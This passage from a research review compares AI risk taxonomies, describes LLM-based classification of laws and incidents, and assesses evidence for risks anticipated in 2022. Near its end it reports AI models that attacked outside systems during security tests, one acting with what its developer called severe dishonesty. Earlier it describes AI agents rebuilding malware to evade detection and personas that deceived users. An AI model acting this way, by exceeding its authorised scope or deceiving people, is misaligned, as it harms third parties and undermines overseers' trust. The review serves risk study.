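Zeng's scheme has separate second-level categories for sexual content, harm to children, and self-harm. When the DeepMind documents mentioned sexual content, they treated it as part of toxic language. Marchal and colleagues give sexual images of adults made without consent and child sexual abuse material their own categories, because companies generally forbid both regardless of use.

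The same subjects dominate lists written for testing and filtering chatbots, according to the undated collection *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*. OpenAI's scheme for content moderation has five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. When Anthropic asked people to provoke bad behaviour from its models, it used 20 labels, including theft, banned substances and human trafficking. DeepMind's lists cover fraud and cyberattacks but have no general entry for helping someone plan a crime.

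This difference seems to come mainly from the purpose of the lists. A moderator has to decide whether to block a particular message, and can recognise a request for help with a burglary, but nobody can identify rising inequality from a single message.

Whether a classification covers labour in the supply chain depends largely on its scope. Shelby and colleagues include exploited labour among social system harms, and DeepMind added the exploitation of data workers in 2023. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have a label for the poor conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content, but only one of the 167 papers they reviewed supports it. Hagendorff's summary of the topics in his review does not mention the subject. Reviews of harms from a finished model are unlikely to find much about the people who helped to build it.

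Misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with people's, is prominent only in Hagendorff's review. None of Shelby's 20 subtypes covers it. The closest category in the policy scheme is the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, which only six of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly covered. However, Zeng and colleagues excluded the policies that companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, where companies would be more likely to discuss misalignment than in their rules for customers.

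### Convergence or inheritance?

The five teams read many of the same papers, so their agreement on categories is weaker evidence that the categories are useful, or at least hard to avoid, than if they had worked independently. All four broad schemes cite a DeepMind taxonomy, and Shelby's review has 11 authors, eight of whom worked at Google, DeepMind's sister company.

Hagendorff explains how repetition can mislead a reviewer. He traced the claim that language models help people create pathogens through the papers repeating it and found only a handful of experiments, which he thought too weak to show that models were more useful than a search engine. His example shows how one finding can turn into many entries in a review, but he was writing in early 2024 and models have become far more capable since, so it is not a guide to the current danger.

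Domínguez Hernández and colleagues published the sources for each of their 14 categories, so we can check how far the categories depend on DeepMind's work. DeepMind's 2022 paper is a source for at least nine of them. If that paper and the 2021 report were both removed, every category would still have sources. Bias would fall from 72 papers to 70, and overdependency from 11 to nine. The detailed labels are less secure, since the one for cyberattack payloads would have only one paper left. The check is incomplete because some of the remaining papers may have taken a risk from DeepMind and cited it.

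The policies provide better evidence of independence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, one of Zeng's sources, deals with privacy, discrimination and automated profiling. It took effect in 2018, three years before DeepMind's first report, so it cannot have taken these concerns from DeepMind. Lawyers and researchers may both have learned of these problems from older cases, but a concern that appears in a binding law and in three reviews does not depend on what one laboratory read. The company policies are weaker evidence because they date from 2023 and 2024, when their drafters could have read the DeepMind papers, and because Google wrote some of them.

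A shared outlook could also produce agreement without copying. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the literature they reviewed mainly reflects European and North American views, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues searched only for work in English. The Chinese policies are an exception. They cover privacy and discrimination, as the other rules do, but add threats to social order, so the countries agree on only part of the list.

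DeepMind's grouping of the risks has much less support than the risks themselves. Its oddest pairing is carbon emissions with job quality. Hagendorff separates the two, as do Domínguez Hernández and colleagues. Zeng's scheme has 16 categories, including one for economic harm but none for the environment. Shelby and colleagues put both under social system harms, but that type also contains misinformation, cultural harms and damage to democracy. All these teams knew of a DeepMind taxonomy, but none kept this pairing as a separate category.

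Human-computer interaction is the heading that later reviews are most likely to have taken from the 2022 paper. Only the two reviews that drew most on that paper give it a separate category. Hagendorff opens his topic on interaction risks by citing that paper alone, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use "human-computer interaction" in the name of their category. Both reviews also cite other work on people who trust chatbots too much, so the risk itself has wider support than the heading.

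Some later classifications openly reuse existing categories. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) draws on 8,356 generated scenarios of AI agents causing trouble at work, 222 real incidents and 11 documented failures. The researchers matched as many of these as they could to a taxonomy by Li and colleagues, then extended it to cover the rest. This method is close to the Repository's and has the same weakness.

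### One shared scheme or several

Zeng and colleagues make a practical case for a single scheme. OpenAI's rules forbid tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviews it, while Google's rules for its Gemma models forbid the unlicensed practice of a profession. A shared list shows that these differently worded rules address much of the same concern. It also shows omissions, such as the missing protection for workers. Zeng and many of the same researchers then based a safety test, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), on the 314 categories, so developers can compare models on the same list of risks. Shelby and colleagues add that different names for similar harms make it harder for engineers, policy staff and others to understand one another.

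The main argument for having several schemes is that people need them for different work. Shevlane's tests for dangerous capabilities and Solaiman's checklist for social impact would both become less useful if forced into one format. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for AI auditors, criticises the Repository for keeping equivalent risks from different sources as separate entries and for not showing how to measure any of them. It also objects that 314 categories take too much effort to apply. The paper promotes a rival scheme, but these are fair descriptions of what an auditor would find difficult. The Repository's separate entries suit a researcher who wants to see what each source originally said.

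IBM's scheme sorts risks by where they originate. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists the groups as training data, inference (running a trained model), output, agentic risks and non-technical risks. These groups can help an engineer decide which part of a system to examine, which was also an aim of DeepMind's 2021 report. But the scheme needs the non-technical group for risks that fit none of the others. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) likewise notes that effects on jobs, communities and the environment do not correspond to any component of an AI system.

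As one compromise, IBM's researchers keep several schemes and publish the links between them in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025). They store their own taxonomy, the Repository, Zeng's categories and two widely used American frameworks in machine-readable form, and record how a risk in one relates to risks in another. A company that has assessed a product under one scheme can look up the related risks in the others, along with suggested remedies.

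Such links can mislead if they present a partial match as exact. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares the EU's AI Act with an international management standard and a framework from the US standards institute NIST. The three differ in legal force, whom they cover and how they define risk, so requirements that look alike may not be interchangeable. The comparison therefore keeps the three verdicts on a system's risk separate.

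Linked schemes look like the better choice, because the five classifications agree much more on risks than on headings. A shared vocabulary for individual risks, such as "a model repeats private data from its training text", would let a lawyer, an engineer and a moderator each arrange the same items to suit their work. But someone would have to keep the links up to date and record category names as well as numbers, since the Repository's paper and website number two subdomains differently.

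## Applying the Repository's categories to laws and incidents

IBM's researchers link several classifications to one another, whereas the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses one, the Repository's domains and subdomains, to sort other collections. The definitions that Slattery and colleagues wrote for published risks are now given as instructions, mostly to language models, which assign laws and news reports to the same categories. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, gives two reasons for using a model: incident reports may soon be too numerous for people to classify, and a program can re-sort old collections whose original categories were incompatible.

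### Laws and other governance documents

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University keeps AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. AGORA includes only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI, so it usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Most of its documents come from the United States, and most are federal.

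The Initiative and CSET began with a pilot in 2025. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. By April 2026 they had classified over 1,000.

The model gives each document a score for every subdomain. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 means it sets out measures in detail, usually in a paragraph or more. A document can cover any number of subdomains, but it covers one only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a bill that creates an oversight committee doesn't count as covering governance failure unless it describes how oversight might fail.

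The model has not always made that distinction correctly. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model applied "governance failure" incorrectly, so the subdomain's high ranking was unreliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns more broadly that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that contain governance-related language. Nearly every law contains such language, so this subdomain's high ranking is still doubtful.

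Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, counted the scores for 684 federal documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. The most and least covered subdomains were:

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 (49%) | 73 |
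| Governance failure | 267 (39%) | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Centralised power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Most mentions are short. In every subdomain, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned the risk set out detailed measures. Toxic content had the highest share, with 17 of 38.

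Two other counts may be swapped. Hung and colleagues list 160 documents on fraud and 112 on cyberattacks and weapons, but their appendix puts each category's definition beside the other's name.

### Reported incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, many of them news stories. Members of the public and specialists submit them, and editors review them. Mylius's tool processes each incident in two steps. In the first, a version of Claude summarises the reports, identifies the harms, and assigns a domain, a subdomain and a cause. In the second, it rates the severity of the harms from the structured summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision, so a person can trace an error. A company called Arcola AI now runs the process, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the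 MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

Severity needed a separate scale because the Repository's categories do not cover what happened to the victim. A driverless car's failure to detect an obstacle belongs under "lack of capability or robustness" whether the car dents a bumper or kills someone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) groups the Repository's domains with schemes that classify the harm an incident caused. Mylius says the domains describe types of risk. His description better fits how the domains work in practice, since he had to add ten categories of harm, including physical harm and financial loss.

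Unlike a law, an incident gets only one domain and one subdomain. The AI Incident Database displays labels for 988 incidents. Malicious use is the largest domain, with 283, followed by system safety and failures (261), discrimination and toxicity (219), misinformation (109), and privacy and security (76). That leaves at most 40 for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms combined. In a later count in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious use made up 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the least reported domain, with no more than three incidents in any year.

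### How often coders agree

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on labels. The team used those labels to compare eight language models.

For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, they used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

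κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but four of the eight models scored below zero against the agreed labels on the same task.

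The domains and subdomains have no natural order, so the team counted exact matches. On domains, most models matched the agreed labels about as often as the reviewers had matched each other. On subdomains, some models fell short of the reviewers' rate by about one incident.

The team acknowledges that ten incidents are too few to establish much. If a model matched eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate would be about 44% to 97%. The human baseline is also easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the reviewers first agreed on six incidents, and each persuaded the other on two of the remaining four. A model that matched the agreed labels on only six incidents would meet the baseline, even though each reviewer would match them on eight.

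After the team rewrote the instructions for the EU risk levels, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the baseline on all five classifications. The team had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so this result may not carry over to others. When the team repeated the task, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model. This shows its answers are stable, but it could still be repeating the same mistakes.

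Rao and colleagues ran a larger test, using a language model to sort the Repository's published risks into the seven domains. The model's labels matched the human ones 83% of the time, and the mismatches were often defensible. For example, one entry described the risk that AI-generated content could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data. The model labeled it misinformation, while the Repository's coder had labeled it discrimination and toxicity.

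There is less evidence for the AGORA documents. Hung and colleagues describe the pilot comparison without giving an agreement figure, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

Models and people can both apply the categories, and they seem to do so fairly consistently at the domain level. This consistency does not show that the categories are the right ones. Coders would also agree almost completely if they sorted incidents by the first letter of the company's name, but they would learn nothing about risk. The incident tool can also only assign existing categories, so it would put a new kind of incident into the nearest one, whereas the Repository's own coders could leave a risk unplaced.

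### One incident that fits two subdomains

A political group might use a language model to write hundreds of false articles about a candidate, and an unrelated company's chatbot might later repeat the claims to voters. The group's campaign would fit subdomain 4.1, which includes large-scale disinformation intended to manipulate politics. The chatbot's answers would fit 3.1, which covers systems that spread false information inadvertently. If the articles also asked for donations to a fake charity, the incident would also fit the subdomain on fraud. A coder has to decide which part of the incident matters most, and may not be able to tell from news reports who wrote the articles or why.

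In the AI Incident Database's figures, category 3.1 has 105 incidents and category 4.1 has 84. The table shows what would happen if some of those 105, say 20, fitted 4.1 equally well.

| Coding rule | 3.1 False information | 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance | All misinformation | All malicious use | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, as published | 105 | 84 | 109 | 283 | 988 |
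| One label, with the 20 moved to 4.1 | 85 | 104 | 89 | 303 | 988 |
| Both labels for the 20 | 105 | 104 | 109 | 303 | 1,008 |

The two subdomains swap places under the second rule, although the incidents are the same. Giving the 20 incidents both labels avoids the choice, but the shares then add up to more than 100%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that a future version could score how relevant each category is to an incident.

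### Scholarly lists, laws and incidents side by side

In April 2026 the Initiative released a website that uses the shared categories to connect its collections. A user picks a domain or subdomain and sees its published risks, reported incidents and governance documents on one page (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026, *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*). They can also search all the collections at once, for example for "facial recognition". Michaels built the site partly because each collection previously had its own address and interface, which made the collections hard for newcomers to use.

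The Navigator puts the collections side by side and leaves users to draw the connections ("co-location rather than synthesis"). Michaels and colleagues limit the comparisons it shows because the collections follow different rules. They warn that each incident is assigned only one domain, even if it spans several, and that the governance documents come mainly from the United States.

Despite those differences, the figures can be roughly compared. The table adds up the subdomain figures within each domain. The federal documents mention just under four subdomains each on average, so their column shows shares of all 2,628 mentions.

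| Domain | Risks in the Repository | Mentions in US federal documents | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 8% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Malicious use | 16% | 15% | 29% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 6% | At most 4%, with the next domain |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 24% | See above |
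| AI system safety and failures | 26% | 23% | 26% |

The Repository and the federal documents are less alike on socioeconomic and environmental harms than they appear. Competition and governance failure, which the Repository's team added to DeepMind's list, account for 518 of the 629 federal mentions of these harms. The harms DeepMind had listed in this area, such as worse jobs and carbon emissions, are in the other four subdomains, which together have 111 mentions, or 4% of all federal mentions.

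The incidents and the Repository have similar figures for system safety, but here too the mix of risks within the domain differs. Of the 261 incidents in that domain, 253 involve a system that lacked capability or robustness. In the Repository, that subdomain makes up less than a third of the domain, and conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities appear almost as often.

### Why none of the three measures risk

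The Repository's percentages depend on how authors divide risks and how often they repeat them, while incident counts depend on what journalists report and what people then submit. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms described in news articles from six countries into the Repository's domains. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common in the articles but hardly appear in the incident database. Journalists evidently write about these risks, but a gradual loss of jobs is not a single event that someone can submit as an incident.

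News coverage also varies with the outlet. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks. Israeli and Indian outlets gave socioeconomic and environmental risks a noticeably smaller share of their coverage than outlets in the other four countries. A database built from different newspapers would therefore probably show a different distribution of risks, even if AI had done the same damage.

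Laws reflect what legislators choose to regulate, and the AGORA counts reflect only part of that. The counts give a bill that never passed the same weight as a law in force, and a section of a flood-monitoring law that names AI as a possible research topic the same weight as a major executive order.

Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with the ratings that 272 specialists gave in the Initiative's survey of AI risks. For each risk and each sector of the economy, they calculated:

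gap = (vulnerability rating − 1) / 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

Ratings run from 1 to 5, so the first term runs from 0 to 1. If the specialists rated a sector's vulnerability to a risk at 5, and 20% of the documents on that risk mentioned the sector, the gap would be 0.8. Finance had the largest overall gap. The specialists typically rated it "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but it appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any domain.

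Finance may still be protected, because banks and insurers already follow many general rules that AGORA leaves out. Hung and colleagues also acknowledge that a rating and a share of documents have no common unit, so the gaps between them can be used to rank sectors but not to measure how much regulation is missing.

The distribution is different again in companies' own documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the 24 subdomains to 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. A language model labelled the relevant passages, and people checked the result for every company and risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged the risk that AI might pursue goals that conflict with people's. Almost no company acknowledged the danger of a race between developers, which 37% of the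 federal documents mention. Some of those documents may be more about winning the race than about its dangers, but companies also have a reason not to tell investors that competition is making their products less safe.

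## What happened to the risks listed as anticipated in 2022

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues expected more of their anticipated risks to become observed ones. By late 2026 there was some evidence on all ten. Under their definition, a laboratory demonstration is enough to make a risk "observed", and by that standard at least eight of the ten have moved from anticipated to observed. It is harder to show that a risk has harmed people outside a laboratory, and that the harm would not have happened without a language model.

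The verdicts below use this stricter test. A risk is "well evidenced" if there are documented cases of language models contributing substantially to the harm. It is "partly evidenced" if there is evidence for only some of the steps leading to the harm, and "unsettled" if the evidence conflicts or cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other causes.

### Fraud and cyberattack: reports on misuse

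The 2022 entry on fraud suggested that a model could keep up a conversation with a victim over several rounds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that did this on a large scale through more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 personas and produced about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Users paid for messages with in-app coins. The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make the video calls and social media contacts that convinced doubtful users.

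Complaints to the police give a better idea of how common such fraud is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 internet crime complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699, partly because investment fraud, which is expensive for victims with or without AI, accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Within investment fraud, the averages were closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 for all complaints.

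The true total may be higher, because many victims do not realise that a scammer used AI, though others may suspect AI where there was none. The label also covers cloned voices and faked videos, so language models account for only part of the $893 million. The bureau did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so no trend is available yet.

The 2022 paper's example of a cyberattack risk was polymorphic malware, which changes its features to avoid detection. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking espionage group using a very similar technique. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

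The 2022 entry described a person writing malicious code with an assistant's help, but it did not predict how much of an attack a model would carry out. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported a case similar to the one described, in which a criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware that AI had written. Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). By September 2026, the company was finding similar methods among governments, criminals and lone activists. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work when attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

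AI mostly made familiar crimes cheaper and faster to commit, as the 2021 report predicted. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious attacks.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that it catches criminals, says that its published cases are not typical of misuse, and sees only what happens on its own systems. Its reports therefore cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are, or how many would have succeeded without AI. Both risks are still well evidenced. The reports are good evidence that such attacks happen, because the company could see both the requests and the model's work.

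### Emotional reliance: a randomised experiment

Weidinger and colleagues predicted that people who see a chatbot as human-like would trust it too much and use it unsafely. Surveys of existing users are a weak test of this because lonely people may be more likely to start using a companion chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses this problem by randomly assigning 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days.

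Chatting with the chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. However, participants who saw more human qualities in it reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see more human qualities in the chatbot.

The second result fits the 2022 prediction but is weaker evidence than the first. The researchers randomly assigned who used the chatbot, but they could not assign who found it human-like. Something else about those participants, such as a recent loss, might explain both their view of the chatbot and its effect on them.

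The overall result is not very reassuring either. The minimum was three and a half hours of conversation over three weeks, far less than a devoted user might spend, and the participants had not sought out a companion. The study also measured social life, while the 2022 entry was mainly about people relying on a system where that is unsafe.

Studies of people who chose a companion chatbot find more signs of dependence. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined social media data with users' own accounts. Users described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), emotional dependence coincided with harm to the relationship between user and chatbot 25 times, the third-highest count. One participant felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like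 I have no one else". This participant's isolation may well have come before the dependence.

People can also rely too much on AI without finding it human-like. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes an experiment in Kenya in which less-skilled entrepreneurs with an AI assistant earned lower revenues and profits than those without one. They were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business, while better performers picked out the useful suggestions. The harm seems to have come from difficulty judging advice, so making the assistant less human-like might not have helped. The evidence partly supports the predicted risk of overreliance, but the predicted cause, human-likeness, may be only one of several.

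### Young workers: payroll records

The 2022 paper expressed less concern about widespread unemployment than about inequality and worse jobs. So far it appears to have been right about unemployment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI, but a growing employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25.

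They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, young workers' employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not represent a 19% loss of jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

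Some details point towards AI as a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. The gap remains after excluding technology firms and accounting for interest rates and remote work. But accounting for education narrows the gap, which is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used.

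An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), had a stronger headline result: a 16% relative decline after controlling for shocks to individual firms, such as company-wide layoffs. In the 2026 version, estimates of this kind still show a decline but depend more on the choice of statistical model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as patterns and say the data cannot establish how much of the decline AI caused.

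Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US central bank began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the fall in hiring to the months between those events. With further controls, the decline among entry-level workers becomes noticeable only in 2024. By then AI was more capable and more companies used it, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

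Other broad measures show little effect. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A large Danish study found that AI changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

Employment in South Korea shows a similar split by age. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, the Bank of Korea counted 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the loss, but those industries gained 173,000 workers in their fifties.

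The 2022 paper used customer service as its example of work that models might automate. IBTimes UK reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that US call-centre employment is 39% below its historical trend. But when one large call centre gave its agents an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour overall. The least experienced and least skilled agents resolved 30% more, while the best agents did not improve. Such tools could therefore narrow the productivity gap among employed agents while leading employers to hire fewer beginners.

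The 2022 paper predicted a different division, between a few well-paid jobs developing technology and many badly paid ones checking its output. None of these studies tests that prediction or shows whether work has become more monotonous or more closely controlled. The verdict on inequality and job quality is therefore "unsettled", even though the gap in young people's employment is well documented.

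### Creative work: the courts

Lawsuits are a poor test of whether the risk to creative work has materialized, because Weidinger and colleagues defined that risk as competition from substitutes that may not infringe copyright. AI companies could win every case even if authors lost their income.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on a closely related question in lawsuits that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta for training models on their books. Both judges decided that the training was fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent, but they disagreed about competition from the models' output. William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, thought that models could flood the market with competing works and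 that training on books without permission would often be illegal for that reason. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered almost no evidence that this had happened to them.

Chhabria's argument is very close to the 2022 prediction, but his ruling leaves open whether the prediction is true. Later cases have not settled the matter. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) covers two of the most important. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a case about how it had obtained pirated copies of books. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool. The tool was a rival product, but the court distinguished it from generative AI.

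Employment figures are no more conclusive. In the Bank of Korea's analysis, employment in publishing fell 27.4%, among the largest falls in the exposed industries, but publishers also employ many people who do not write. Sales or commissions would be better evidence, especially if researchers compared the kinds of writing that models imitate well with the kinds they imitate badly.

At least one company has used the predicted method. A French advertising agency used Claude to write articles, and to rewrite those of real journalists, for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most attracted few genuine readers, so they probably took little business from the publications they copied. SIEPR also describes an experiment in which AI improved the stories of less-skilled writers but made the stories more alike. The 2022 entry did not mention this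 possible loss of variety. It is still unclear how much, if at all, AI has reduced creative workers' income.

### Evidence on the other five risks

**Inferring private traits.** The 2022 entry was about a model inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from what someone types. Recent research has gone further and identified the person. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used models with web search to link six of 24 publicly available interviews with scientists to specific published work, which in some cases identified the interviewee. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to people's online accounts. Someone who has a person's name can look up much else about them, but these research demonstrations do not show how often anyone uses the method to cause harm.

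**Surveillance and censorship.** Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude for surveillance. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used it to build a system that collects mobile phone data. The system covers 25 million SIM cards and operates without court orders, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Звіт Anthropic про зловживання Claude розкриває деталі масштабних кібератак*. This supports the prediction that models would make mass surveillance cheaper. But DeepMind's researchers had expected a model to read people's messages, and the consultant in Mali seems to have used Claude mainly for programming. The reports do not describe a comparable case of censorship.

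**Exploiting trust.** *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people tell a chatbot more when they feel that it does not judge them, which supports the first half of the 2022 prediction. The second half is that somebody misuses what they disclose. Some users of the fake dating apps disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the AI persona kept pretending to be human. This case fits the prediction only partly, because the apps presented the personas as real people and the studio was more interested in users' money than in their private information.

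**Nudging, deception or manipulation.** The same apps are clear evidence of deception, since the studio had instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated. The 2022 paper focused more on the risk that a system might learn to deceive without anyone asking it to. A 2026 UK government test, described below, is closer to that risk.

**Unequal access.** The Census Bureau conservatively estimates that about 20% of US firms use AI. Use is most common among large firms and in technology and finance. The 2022 paper focused more on poor and remote populations without good internet connections, whom a survey of US firms doesn't cover. In the Kenyan experiment, some people did worse with the tool, which suggests that access may not be enough. Companies also withhold their models from some countries, a cause of unequal access that the 2022 entry did not list.

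| Anticipated risk in 2022 | Best evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Design | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly inferring sensitive information | Six of 24 interviews linked to published work (Li) | Researcher's demonstration | Partly evidenced |
| Code for cyber security threats | AI agents rebuilding malware and carrying out thefts of data (Anthropic) | Developer's investigations | Well evidenced |
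| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 25,000 people contacted by fake dating profiles (Anthropic); $893 million in AI-related losses (FBI) | Developer's investigation; crime complaints | Well evidenced |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | A system covering 25 million SIM cards in Mali (24tv.ua) | News reports of a developer's investigation | Well evidenced for surveillance, unsettled for censorship |
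| Overreliance on human-like systems, or unsafe use | No overall social effect in 21 days; larger reported effects where users saw human qualities | Randomised experiment with 183 people | Partly evidenced |
| Exploiting trust to reach private information | Greater disclosure to chatbots that seem not to judge (*How AI Companionship Develops*) | Research on companion chatbots | Partly evidenced |
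| Nudging, deception or manipulation | AI personas that hid what they were (Anthropic) | Developer's investigation | Partly evidenced |
| Inequality and job quality | A 19% employment gap for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Payroll records, without proof of cause | Unsettled |
| Undermining creative economies | Two judges who disagreed about competition from AI output | Court rulings | Unsettled |
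| Unequal access to benefits | Uneven use among US firms; losses among less-skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs (SIEPR) | Surveys; field experiment | Partly evidenced |

### Harms outside the original scope

The 2022 paper did not cover systems that combine language with other media. In 2025, victims told the FBI that they had lost more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which criminals pretend that a relative is in trouble and may clone the relative's voice.

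The paper also no longer named help with weapons as a risk. Anthropic now investigates seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons. In May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not regard its biological cases as evidence of an imminent threat, partly because the research can also serve medicine.

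The most important omission is harm that no user intends. In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI models had acted against real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and CNN reported one at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described another in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The Institute said its incident caused no harm, but Anthropic, whose model was involved, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

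These incidents have no obvious place in the 2021 report or the 2022 paper. In both, malicious use requires a person who intends to cause harm, and the testers did not intend to attack outsiders. The dishonesty in the Institute's test does fit part of the 2022 entry on manipulation, which includes the risk that a system might deceive someone "to achieve an overarching objective". But that entry was about conversations with users, and the people affected here were not using the model.

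The 2023 framework lists security threats under malicious use, so the same difficulty arises, and no other entry fits better.

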